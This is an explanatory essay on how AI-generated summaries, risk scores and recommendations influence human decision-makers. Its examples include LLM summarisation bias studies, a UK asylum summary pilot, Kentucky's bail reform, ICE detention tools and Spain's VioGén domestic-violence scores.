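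A reader who doesn't know how a summary was designed can be worse off than the judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no form of communication would let the prosecutor get a judge who reasons correctly about the design to convict more than 60 percent of defendants. That limit doesn't protect a loan officer who wrongly believes that "steady payer" appears only on safe files. If the sales department put the label on all 100 files, she would approve every loan and the bank would lose $100,000. She would eventually notice the problem if someone told her which loans had failed.

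Most people who write summary templates probably don't plan to steer decisions. The model still matters to them because it shows that a bank can't rule out steering by checking that every summary is true and every officer is competent.

### What language models change

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they came from, looking for conclusions that were broader than the original. A summary might apply a result to a whole category of people, move it from the past tense to the present, or turn a finding into advice. In one abstract, researchers reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo for 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an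 effective and safe treatment option", without mentioning the doses or the 26 weeks.

Peters and Chin-Yee also tried adding an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies. For 100 medical abstracts, the share of texts with a generalised conclusion was as follows:

| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
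| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude, so an operations department that added such a line to its template might think it had solved the problem when it had not. Reducing the randomness of the models' output to its minimum helped more, cutting the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76 percent. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. Vendors have since replaced most of these models, and newer ones need their own tests, especially since several newer models in this study did worse than the older ones.

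The percentages measure departures from the text, some of which are harmless. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as a broader claim, but few doctors would treat a patient differently because of it. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. Turning a finding into advice is more serious because it adds a value judgement that the researchers may have deliberately left to others.

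Another way to find bias in summaries is to change only one fact about the person. Rickman's *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025) did this with social workers' notes on 617 older people from a London local authority. Rickman created a male and a female version of each note and had four models summarise both. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women. Google's Gemma used about 5 percent more words about physical health, and 8 percent more about mental health, for men than for women. It used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men. In one pair of summaries, the man went into hospital after a fall with "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

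Gemma's summaries of women mostly left out facts rather than inventing them, so checking for false statements would have missed the problem. Rickman searched for diagnoses that the models had invented and found 18 in about 1.6 million checks. The wording for women was also more positive, which could count against them because councils allocate care by need, and a person who seems to be coping may get less.

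Rickman did not measure whether anybody got less care, and a social worker who meets the woman in person may correct the impression. The notes were also short, at 200 to 500 words. Still, the two models described the same women noticeably differently, so whoever picks a model for a council has some practical power over how the women's needs appear. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* (2026) concludes from this experiment that choosing the model is "itself a clinical decision". A good result in one test may not settle that choice, however. Rickman cites research by Zhang and colleagues that found higher gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content.

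People outside an organisation can influence its summaries too. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give too much weight to fake reviews. The software looks for themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews resemble one another more than real ones do. A seller who buys fake reviews can therefore shape the summary without access to the software.

### Did readers decide differently?

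These studies compare texts, but a changed text matters to practical power only if it changes a decision. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) also starts by comparing texts. The researchers had four small or older models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and used GPT-4o-mini to label each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in about 22 percent of cases.

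Most of these changes were to or from neutral, and not all of them were distortions. One reviewer praised a tablet's price, apps and speed, complained about its storage, and in the end returned it. GPT-4o-mini rated the review neutral but rated GPT-3.5's summary of it negative. A shopper might reasonably think the summary had captured the point of the review.

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for the originals. This is direct evidence that a summary can change a decision, but nobody spent any money, and the researchers had picked examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. In the earlier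 tests on reviews, the four models turned a negative original into a positive summary only 1.4 to 2.2 percent of the time. The 32-point gap therefore reflects the worst summaries, and the average summary probably has a much smaller effect.

Instructions did little to keep the tone the same. When Alessa and colleagues told one Llama 3 model to be an unbiased summariser, its rate of changed labels fell from 21.9 to 21.0 percent for news and rose from 14.5 to 15.2 percent for reviews. Making the model less likely to use negative words lowered the rate for reviews to 13.6 percent, but it also raised the share of summaries that relied too heavily on the start of the review from 7 to 18 percent.

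Sometimes the reader of a summary is also software. *CogBias* cites two 2024 studies in which language models showed framing effects comparable to people's. If a bank used one model to summarise files and another to recommend outcomes, the first model's wording could influence the second model's recommendation before the loan officer saw anything.

### Asylum interviews in 49 minutes

Britain's Home Office has tested AI summaries on decisions with much higher stakes. Its caseworkers decide asylum claims partly from interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a tool that condenses a transcript into a short document. The Home Office ran two eight-week pilots in 2024 and logged 334 cases from up to 60 caseworkers who used the tool and 95 cases from 15 who didn't.

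Caseworkers with summaries spent 23 minutes less reviewing transcripts, a 32 percent reduction that implies about 49 minutes per case instead of 72. In a survey, 77 percent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 percent thought it gave the right amount of information. Only 26 of the 60 caseworkers in the first pilot answered, and the officials left out replies from the second pilot because there were so few.

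Technical specialists reviewed every summary for accuracy before any caseworker saw it. They removed 9 percent because of mistakes or missing information, and caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way. The pilot therefore tested only summaries that had passed review, and it can't show how caseworkers would cope with the rest. If the Home Office used the tool without the review, about one claim in eleven could come with a faulty summary. If it kept the review, and a specialist needed more than 23 minutes to compare a summary with its transcript, the tool would take more staff time than it saved.

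The inspection may also have missed things. Byline Times (2025) cites a report by the news outlet Context that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it gave them incorrect information. The official evaluation was milder, finding that 23 percent were not fully confident in the summaries. Caseworkers could not easily settle such doubts, because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said they saved little time because the references were missing.

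Assessors reviewed a sample of decisions from each group and upheld a similar proportion in each. None of the faults they recorded related to the tool. The officials also compared outcomes for the most common nationality and found no significant difference, but they acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test every group. Even in a single comparison across all 429 cases, chance alone could have produced a gap of 11 percentage points if about half of the claims in each group had succeeded. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a critique by a campaign group, adds that outsiders do not know whether the faulty summaries were more common for some nationalities, languages or complicated cases.

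The officials looked for undue influence by interviewing 11 caseworkers, none of whom felt that the summary had affected their decisions. This is weak evidence because the caseworkers saw only one summary per claim. People in the disease experiment also saw only one version of the problem, so they could not know that they would have chosen differently after reading the other. To find out whether the summary's wording mattered, the Home Office would have had to give different caseworkers different accurate summaries of the same interview.

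Ministers have emphasised that a person still decides. In April 2026, an MP asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries away from caseworkers. The minister Alex Norris described the tool as an aid that caseworkers cannot use to decide a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). His answer concerns formal authority, and the summary could still have a great deal of practical power or none. It is also unclear how far the tool has spread. In *Saving time, risking lives*, Alsherif (2026) wrote on 14 January that its roll-out was due that month, but in an undated answer on Parallel Parliament, a minister said it was not yet in operational use. According to SOAS's event page *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, applicants are not told when caseworkers use these tools, so they are badly placed to point out an omission.

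### What people leave out

A caseworker without a summary may also miss something important in a long file. Rickman makes the case for summaries in social care before he criticises them. Some people's records span decades, no practitioner can read them all, and people have come to avoidable harm because staff did not know about important details in the file. He also cites research in which language models summarised health records accurately and outperformed people.

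Human summaries are slanted too. When Simon and Dearborn gave executives the same business case, those from each department found their own department's kind of problem in it. Scientists also slant their summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee found that 54 percent of the 200 abstracts they used already contained a generalised conclusion, and they cite earlier research in which science reporters often exaggerated findings.

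Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries with expert ones, using 100 medical articles that experts had already summarised for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were about as cautious as the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times higher in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek than in the experts' summaries. But these experts were writing for other experts. Peters and Chin-Yee expect that press offices, which have reasons to promote their university's research, would compare less well with the models. Similarly, a bank may gain by replacing an overworked clerk with software that would be a poor substitute for a specialist.

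Software is at least easier to examine than a clerk. Rickman could give a model the same 617 notes twice, changing only the gender, at six different summary lengths. A clerk would recognise the repeated case and might write more carefully once she realised what he was testing. The bank could run the same experiment on its own template by taking a thousand old files, changing "carpenter" to "accountant", and counting how often the summary leaves out the contracts.

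## Risk scores and recommendations

Next to the half-page summary, the loan officer sees the carpenter's score of 12 percent and the words "recommended: decline". Banks rarely publish how they produce such scores or recommendations, but Kentucky's courts used a score that anybody could work out by hand. After an arrest, an American judge sets bail, the conditions for release until trial. If those conditions include money, defendants who can't raise it stay in jail.

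From March 2011 to June 2013, pretrial officers, who are court employees, scored Kentucky's defendants with the same 12 yes-or-no questions (listed in Albright 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*). A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, a past conviction for felony escape added 3, and a charge in one of the more serious felony classes added only 1. The officer converted the total, which could run from 0 to 24, into a label ("low" for 0 to 5, "moderate" for 6 to 13, "high" for 14 or more). The officer could tell the judge the label by phone, but not the points. The judge then decided within a few minutes.

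### From an arrest record to a recommendation

Somebody had to choose what to predict before anyone could write the questions. Kentucky chose "pretrial misconduct", which meant either a new arrest or a missed court date. A defendant who oversleeps and misses his hearing therefore counts the same as one arrested for robbery. Data cannot show whether they should count the same. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a large mid-Atlantic city scored the two outcomes separately.

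A risk score can do harm even when its predictions are accurate, if it predicts the wrong outcome. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that helped American health systems pick patients for extra care by predicting how much each patient would cost. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software ranked Black patients as needing less help.

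The next step is to collect data on past cases. Analysts can learn only from defendants whom judges released, because somebody in jail can't miss a court date. Arrest records also depend on where the police patrol. Even a simple fact can be hard to establish. Kentucky's officers counted a defendant's local address as verified only if at least five people, reached through his phone, confirmed it. A defendant with 12 points whose friends didn't pick up would get 2 more and move from "moderate" to "high".

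Setting the weights is the most statistical step. Kentucky's analysts fitted a regression, which estimates how strongly each answer is associated with later misconduct, and they revised the weights on 18 March 2011. Under the old weights, a defendant with no verified address or means of support, a pending case, a misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug abuse scored 10 or 11 points, depending on whether a reference would vouch for him, and was a moderate risk. Under the new weights, the same defendant scored 14 and was a high risk. Analysts can at least check which weights better match what released defendants went on to do. The type of model may matter less than people expect. In the mid-Atlantic city, a simple points system predicted misconduct almost as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

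Cut-offs and labels are harder to justify with data. Records can show how often people with 13 points get into trouble, but not whether that rate should be called "moderate". Labels also discard information. Kentucky's judges heard the same label for 6 points and 13, but a different one for 14. None of the labels came with a probability, so judges learned that one group was riskier than another but not how risky either was.

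| Step | Kentucky's choice | Can data settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A new arrest or a missed court date | No |
| Data | Court records, interviews and phone checks | Partly: analysts can find errors, but can't see what jailed defendants would have done |
| Weights | Points from a regression on past cases | Mostly |
| Cut-offs and labels | "High" from 14 points | No, though data can show the misconduct rate in each group |
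| Recommendation | No money bail for "low" or "moderate" | No |

The last row shows the clearest value judgement. About 90 percent of Kentucky's cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32 percent of defendants without money bail. To keep that rate, the legislature would have recommended leniency only for scores below 4. It chose scores below 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail. It could have used the same scores with a cutoff of 2 and recommended money bail more often.

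Value judgements can also enter earlier, where they are harder to spot. Since 2012, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a tool to recommend which migrants to detain. Evans and Koulish (2020) say they were the first researchers to gain access to its algorithm. In *Manipulating Risk*, they argue that it followed enforcement policy and political preferences, although ICE presented it as a measure of flight risk and danger to the public. Kentucky's legislature, by contrast, put its recommendation in a law that anyone could read and oppose.

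### Kentucky's judges get advice

Organisations usually introduce predictions and recommendations together, which makes it hard to tell which of them changes people's decisions. Kentucky introduced them separately. Its judges already had access to the risk labels when House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011. The law left the scores and labels unchanged but recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk ones. A judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

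Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared the two groups before and after the law using records of about 131,000 first bail decisions. This method, called differences-in-differences, uses the high-risk cases to estimate what would have happened to the others without the new advice. If judges had become more lenient in general that summer, high-risk defendants should have benefited too.

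Before the law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, judges granted it to 31 percent of them. The law raised that share by about 15 percentage points, or roughly half. The two groups had followed parallel trends beforehand, and the rise appeared at every risk score from 0 to 13. On these figures, the recommendation changed about one decision in seven, although judges still set money bail in more than half of the cases where the law advised against it.

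But the law had about 110 sections, and some of them could have affected the comparison. One told the police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which changed who came before a judge, so Albright left those offences out. Another required judges to consider the risk labels, which had previously been optional. For judges who had ignored the labels, the prediction and the recommendation arrived on the same day, so part of the 50 percent rise could be due to the prediction.

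### Thirteen points and fourteen

A second design compares defendants just below and just above the cut-off. Defendants with 13 points are much like those with 14, but only those with 13 got the recommendation for leniency. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it.

The recommendation can't explain that whole gap, because people who scored 13 were also labeled "moderate" instead of "high", and fewer of them had a past felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was already 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap from the later one, a method economists call differences-in-discontinuities, leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Among defendants who scored 14, 16 percent avoided money bail, so 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40 percent.

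It still doesn't remove the effect of judges who began using the labels because of the law. To estimate how many there were, Albright used the cut-off between scores of 5 and 6, where the label changes from "low" to "moderate" but the recommendation stays the same. The gap at that cut-off was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If the labels had the same effect whenever judges heard them, judges must have been using them in about 80 percent of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9).

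The law therefore introduced the labels in the remaining 20 percent of cases. Judges had already used them in 80 percent, so even if the labels caused the whole 6.5-point gap before the law, their effect was at most 8.1 points in the cases where judges used them. Extending them to the remaining 20 percent could then account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, so the recommendation raised lenient decisions by between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or about 30 to 40 percent.

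This range is less certain than it looks because it is based on less than three months of data from before the law and leaves out the sampling error in each estimate. If judges had used the labels in only half of cases, the same calculation would put the lower end at about zero.

The best evidence that the recommendation had an effect apart from the label comes from defendants who were plainly low risk. About 7 percent of cases involved a misdemeanour and a defendant with a score of 0, meaning no past convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. Judges had already released 66 percent of these defendants without money bail, and that share rose by about 15 percentage points after the law. Since judges could see that these defendants were low risk without a score, the recommendation itself is the most likely cause.

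Albright also cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl's 2012 study of American sentencing guidelines, which recommend a range of punishments for each case. Court staff sometimes calculated the range too high or too low, and these errors changed the sentences defendants received. The judges were therefore relying on the recommendation as well as the facts of the case.

### Who takes the blame

Albright thinks Kentucky's recommendation changed decisions by protecting judges from blame. If a judge releases someone without money bail and he then commits a crime, everybody can see the mistake, but if she sets bail he can't pay, nobody finds out whether he would have behaved well. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that lenders are in the same position, because they can see which loans fail but not which refused borrowers would have repaid. This imbalance pushes people towards the harsher decision.

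A short calculation shows how advice can offset a judge's fear of blame. Let p be the chance that a defendant released without money bail will commit misconduct, and M the blame the judge expects if he does. Let q be the chance that money bail would keep him in jail, and D how much the judge minds jailing someone. In Albright's model, nobody blames a judge for what a defendant does after she sets money bail. She therefore releases him without it when pM is less than qD.

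Suppose q is 0.5, D is 1 and M is 5. She is then lenient only when the risk of misconduct is below 10 percent. If the legislature recommends leniency, she can say afterwards that she followed the law. Suppose this halves the blame from 5 to 2.5. Her limit rises to 20 percent, so a defendant with a risk of 15 percent now goes home, although she thinks he is as dangerous as before. This mechanism doesn't depend on inattentive review, because it works even if she listened to every word of the phone call.

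Advice to be harsh has the opposite effect, because it makes leniency riskier for the person who signs. Albright quotes a school therapist on ignoring a high-risk rating: "you're just going to let them go?" In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail killed someone, and critics pointed out that the bail had not matched the risk assessment. The loan officer may fear similar blame. Her manager can ask why she ignored the screen if she approves the carpenter and he stops paying, but nobody will question her for declining him.

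So a recommendation can reduce an existing bias or add to it. Kentucky's advice countered the judges' reasons to be harsh, whereas the bank's "decline" recommendation gives a cautious officer another reason to refuse.

The Kentucky results rule out the idea that recommendations matter only as information about risk, but they don't show that fear of blame is the reason they matter. Some judges may have followed the recommendations because they came from the legislature, and others may have changed their minds about how much risk the public accepts. A few may have been reluctant to depart from a recommendation because they would have to give a reason. Each of these would make judges more lenient toward low- and moderate-risk defendants and leave high-risk cases unchanged, as the liability theory also predicts. A sharper test would compare judges who face a contested election soon with those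 who don't, since they have different amounts to lose from a visible mistake.

Angelova and colleagues found that many judges in the mid-Atlantic city detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. The judges may have feared being the next judge in the news, or they may simply have overreacted to a vivid event.

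### When ICE's tool stopped recommending release

ICE's risk assessment tool originally had three possible recommendations: detain the migrant, release him, or refer the case to a supervisor. In 2017, ICE changed the tool so that it never recommended release. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found that release decisions then fell from around 10 percent of all decisions to around 5 percent.

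Officers could still order a release on their own initiative, and some did, but supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they departed from the tool. That added risk is a concrete example of what the liability theory describes. The tool's recommendation influenced the officer and may also have given her supervisor a reason to question her decision.

The study is weaker evidence than Kentucky's about the effect of recommendations alone. Albright points out that ICE's predictions changed at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the fall each change caused. About 5 in 100 outcomes changed from release to detention, not half of all cases, because officers had already been detaining nearly everybody.

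### When no advice is better

If people follow advice partly to protect themselves, they will sometimes follow it even when they know it is wrong. Albright cites a theoretical model by McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) in which a recommendation changes a decision-maker's preferences as well as her beliefs. The decision-maker treats the recommended action as a reference point and is averse to departing from it, perhaps because departures attract audits or because a loss feels worse when she has gone against advice. She then responds to the recommendation more strongly than the information in it justifies.

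The model's remedy is to withhold some recommendations. Suppose that 60 of the bank's next 100 files are clear and 40 are unclear. On the clear files, the software is right 95 percent of the time and the officer, working alone, 85 percent. On the unclear files, where the decision may depend on a phone call about somebody's summers, the officer is right 75 percent of the time and the software 60 percent. For simplicity, assume that she never dares to depart from a recommendation.

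| Recommendations shown | Right on 60 clear files | Right on 40 unclear files | Total right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 30 | 81 |
| On every file | 57 | 24 | 81 |
| Only on clear files | 57 | 30 | 87 |

Giving advice on every file leaves the bank no better off than giving none, because the losses on unclear files cancel out the gains on clear ones. Giving advice only on the clear files produces six more correct decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess show more generally that a cautious rule, which gives advice only when following it can confidently be expected to improve on what the person would do alone, offers the best protection against the worst case.

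The rule requires the bank to know where its officers do better than its software, which few banks have measured. Also, if an officer learns that the software gives no recommendation only on difficult files, she may refuse them all to be safe. Kentucky's law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and judges treated them much as before, which gives some reason for optimism.

Strong responses to advice are not always a problem, either. If a judge cares more about her reputation than the public would want, a recommendation that pushes her towards leniency may bring her decisions closer to what the public wants. Albright calls this use of scores "algorithmic social engineering", a term borrowed from Cowgill and Stevenson. Whether it improves decisions depends on whether the legislature or the judge weighs the errors better, and people with different views on bail will answer that differently.

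### Fewer money bails, about as many people in jail

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), an earlier study of the same Kentucky law, Stevenson found a marked change in the kind of bail judges set but only a small rise in the number of defendants released before trial. Even that rise faded as judges went back to their old habits. Taken alone, Albright's results suggest that the law's recommendation had a lot of practical power, while Stevenson's suggest that it had little.

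Avoiding money bail is a different outcome from staying out of jail, because money bail sends a defendant to jail only if he can't pay it. Before the law, 31 of every 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants avoided money bail, and afterwards about 46 did. If 10 of the extra 15 would have found the money anyway, the law kept only 5 out of jail. The other 10 got a smaller benefit, because they no longer had to find the money.

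Two things could produce a pattern like this. The judges may have extended leniency first to defendants with jobs and families, who were also the most likely to pay. Albright also examined only the first bail decision. In Kentucky, if a defendant hasn't paid within 24 hours, the pretrial officer informs the court and the judge can change the terms, so some defendants whom the recommendation helped at the first decision would have got out at the second anyway. Similarly, much of the extra saving from automatic pension enrolment disappeared at later steps.

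The two studies also treat time differently. Albright's estimate averages the effect over about two years after the law, so it can be large even if the effect shrank towards the end. A legislature that looked only at the first months, or only at the forms judges filled in, would have overestimated how many people its advice kept out of jail.

In Virginia, judges see a risk score when they sentence people for certain felonies. Stevenson and Doleac report in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones, so the scores did influence judges. But the judges seemed to use them less over time, and reoffending did not clearly fall.

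Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient with young defendants, whose age raised their scores. Judges have long held that the young are less to blame for what they do, and a sentence is partly a punishment. The judges could therefore accept that a 19-year-old was likely to reoffend and still think that he deserved a shorter sentence. Young people do reoffend more often, so this leniency is an error if only prediction matters. But the score's designers made a value judgement when they chose to predict only reoffending, and here the override corrected it.

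### The tenth of judges who beat the algorithm

Bail is a better setting for testing whether overrides improve predictions, because the law gives judges a narrower task. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. They receive a report with two scores from 1 to 6, a recommendation, and details that the algorithm doesn't use, such as a description of the alleged offence. They release far fewer defendants once the recommendation changes from release to detention, but they often override it for both low-risk and high-risk defendants.

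A judge can depart from the recommendation simply because she wants to release more or fewer people than the tool's designers intended. To separate this preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 75 of every 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the city had instead released the 75 with the lowest risk scores.

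That question is hard to answer because some of those 75 were in jail, and nobody knows what they would have done outside. But the city assigns judges to cases roughly at random, so a lenient judge releases many of the people whom a strict judge would have jailed, and their behaviour shows what similar defendants do when free. The researchers followed the trend from strict judges to lenient ones and extended it to an imaginary judge who released everyone below a given score. Without this step, the data would show only that somewhere between 0 and 98 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

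With it, an estimated 90 percent did worse. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, over what the algorithm would have produced at the same release rate.

 Nearly 70 percent of judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They were similar to their colleagues in age, politics and experience, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, but differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the less accurate judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race when deciding on money bail, while the more accurate judges gave more to mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant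 could pay.

These results count against the idea that recommendations dominate judges, because the judges exercised their own discretion. They also count against the assumption that discretion corrects the tool. A judge who overrides a recommendation takes back practical power over that case, but in this city the judge's prediction was usually worse than the tool's.

Researchers have found a similar pattern in other professions. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode a hiring test hired worse employees. In another study, by Abaluck and colleagues, doctors often departed from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat without a good medical reason. Yet Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less closely than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't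 fit.

The bank therefore can't tell from the number of overrides whether its loan officer is one of the few who should make them. It would have to check whether the loans she approved against the recommendation were repaid. For the loans she refused against it, the bank would face the same problem as the courts, because it can't know whether an applicant who never got a loan would have repaid it. If the bank assigned files to its officers at random, it could learn something about the applicants she refuses by checking whether similar applicants repaid loans that her colleagues approved.

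## What the final reviewer adds

The judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, but they made better use of information it lacked. The right to override is therefore not enough for a reviewer to improve decisions.

### Five conditions

To reverse the refusal of the carpenter's loan for a good reason, the loan officer needs independent information about him that the score and summary leave out. She also needs time to read it, the competence to judge what it means, permission to depart from the recommendation, and confidence that nobody will penalise her for doing so. In each row of this table, she lacks one of these and has the other four.

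| What she lacks | What happens to the carpenter's file |
|---|---|
| Independent information | The bank shows her only the summary, so she never learns about the contracts on page 31 |
| Time | She could open the file, but today's quota leaves her two minutes for it |
| Competence | She reads the contracts but can't tell whether they make his income reliable |
| Permission | She is sure he would repay, but the system only lets her turn approvals into refusals |
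| Freedom from penalties | She could approve him, but every override lowers her bonus |

The final reviewer signs a refusal in every row, and the bank's records would look the same if she had studied the file for an hour and agreed with the score.

Other writers divide the conditions differently. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and list knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. They point out that a pause button is useless to somebody who can't tell what the software has done. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, add incentives and mental engagement, though they argue for more research and present no new data.

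The officer corrects an error only if all five conditions hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose the software gets 10 of 100 files wrong. Of those 10, 80 percent meet the first condition, 80 percent of the remaining files meet the second, and so on. The officer then corrects 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, of the errors, which is about three files. If the bank gives her all the time she needs but changes nothing else, she corrects about four. If it forbids her to depart from the recommendation, she corrects none, even if the other four conditions always hold.

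She can also introduce errors. If she wrongly changes 4 percent of the 90 files the software got right, she spoils between three and four, slightly more than she repairs. The bank would then make better decisions without her review, although it might still want her for other reasons, such as hearing an applicant's complaint.

Even experts can lack the power to change how an algorithm is used. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes how England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

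### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. A person with this bias may follow the system's wrong advice or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight to see how often they missed problems. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97 percent of the important events, while students with a usually reliable aid responded to only 59 percent of the events it failed to flag. A loan officer who assumes the summary includes everything important could overlook page 31 for the same reason.

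Wrong advice can mislead specialists too. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. The drop was larger for inexperienced radiologists, from 80 to 20 percent.

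This is partly a side effect of good advice. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, someone who finds that a system is nearly always right gains little by checking it. Passi and Singh similarly argue that reliable AI agents can be harder to supervise because their users become complacent.

People also make the opposite mistake and give good advice too little weight. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to judge simplified versions of real loan applications, and paid them 10 cents for each correct decision. Those who saw an AI model's full score were only about 2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw no score. Using the score properly would have raised their accuracy by about another 10 points.

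In this experiment, the application gave the specialists no useful information beyond what the AI had already taken into account. They would have made better decisions by following the score every time, so their independent judgement made them worse. The AI helped experienced specialists less than newer ones. Women and men were about equally accurate without it, but men gained nearly four times as much from it because they were more willing to rely on it.

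Whether a reviewer helps depends on how she compares with the system. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better.

### VioGén: Spain's domestic violence scores

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, the police assess her risk with VioGén, software that the interior ministry introduced in most of the country in 2007. In the 2019 version, an officer answered 35 questions, such as whether the man had used a weapon or threatened suicide. The software added up the weighted answers and assigned one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. The level determined the woman's protection, which ranged from occasional follow-up calls to round-the-clock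 surveillance.

Officers keep the risk level that the software assigns in 95 percent of cases, according to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). Eticas took this figure from a 2014 study because the ministry never gave it access to the data. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites the same study. Officials gave about the same figure for The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), but it is unclear whether they had measured it again.

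The officers may have agreed with most of the scores, but conditions for effective review were often poor. The New York Times reports that some officers were each responsible for more than 100 women, and Eticas cites research that found officers relied more on the software when the pandemic increased their workload.

Officers can also correct the software in only one direction. The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), which contains the current rules, makes the officer responsible for the final decision, whether or not he agrees with the software, but allows him only to raise the risk level. This protects women from an officer who underestimates the danger, which is the more serious error. It also prevents him from lowering a score that is too high, even if another woman needs the patrol more.

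According to Eticas, the ministry's designers set the cut-offs in an earlier version partly to match the number of women at each level to the limited resources available to protect them. A "low" rating therefore depended on police budgets as well as danger, and an officer who saw only the label could not tell how much each had contributed.

The officer still has more influence than a 5 percent override rate suggests, because he fills in the form. If he marks "not known" for the question about weapons, the software can't count a weapon that the neighbours saw. He is both preparer and reviewer, and probably has more practical power as preparer. The Ministerio del Interior accepts that the software's accuracy depends closely on these answers, and tells officers to compare several sources. Officers have up to 72 hours to finalise the first assessment.

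In January 2022, Lobna Hemid reported that her husband had beaten her with a piece of broken furniture. VioGén rated her risk as low and the police accepted the rating. Seven weeks later, her husband killed her. The New York Times found that nobody had interviewed her neighbours or the staff at her children's school, who said they had seen signs of trouble. A police report noted that she was tired during the interview and wanted to go home. An officer who had only her answers could not have learned what the neighbours knew by thinking harder about the score.

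A second reviewer doesn't help much if she relies on the same score. In 2016, VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman's risk as negligible after her husband punched and choked her. The next day, she asked a judge for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later.

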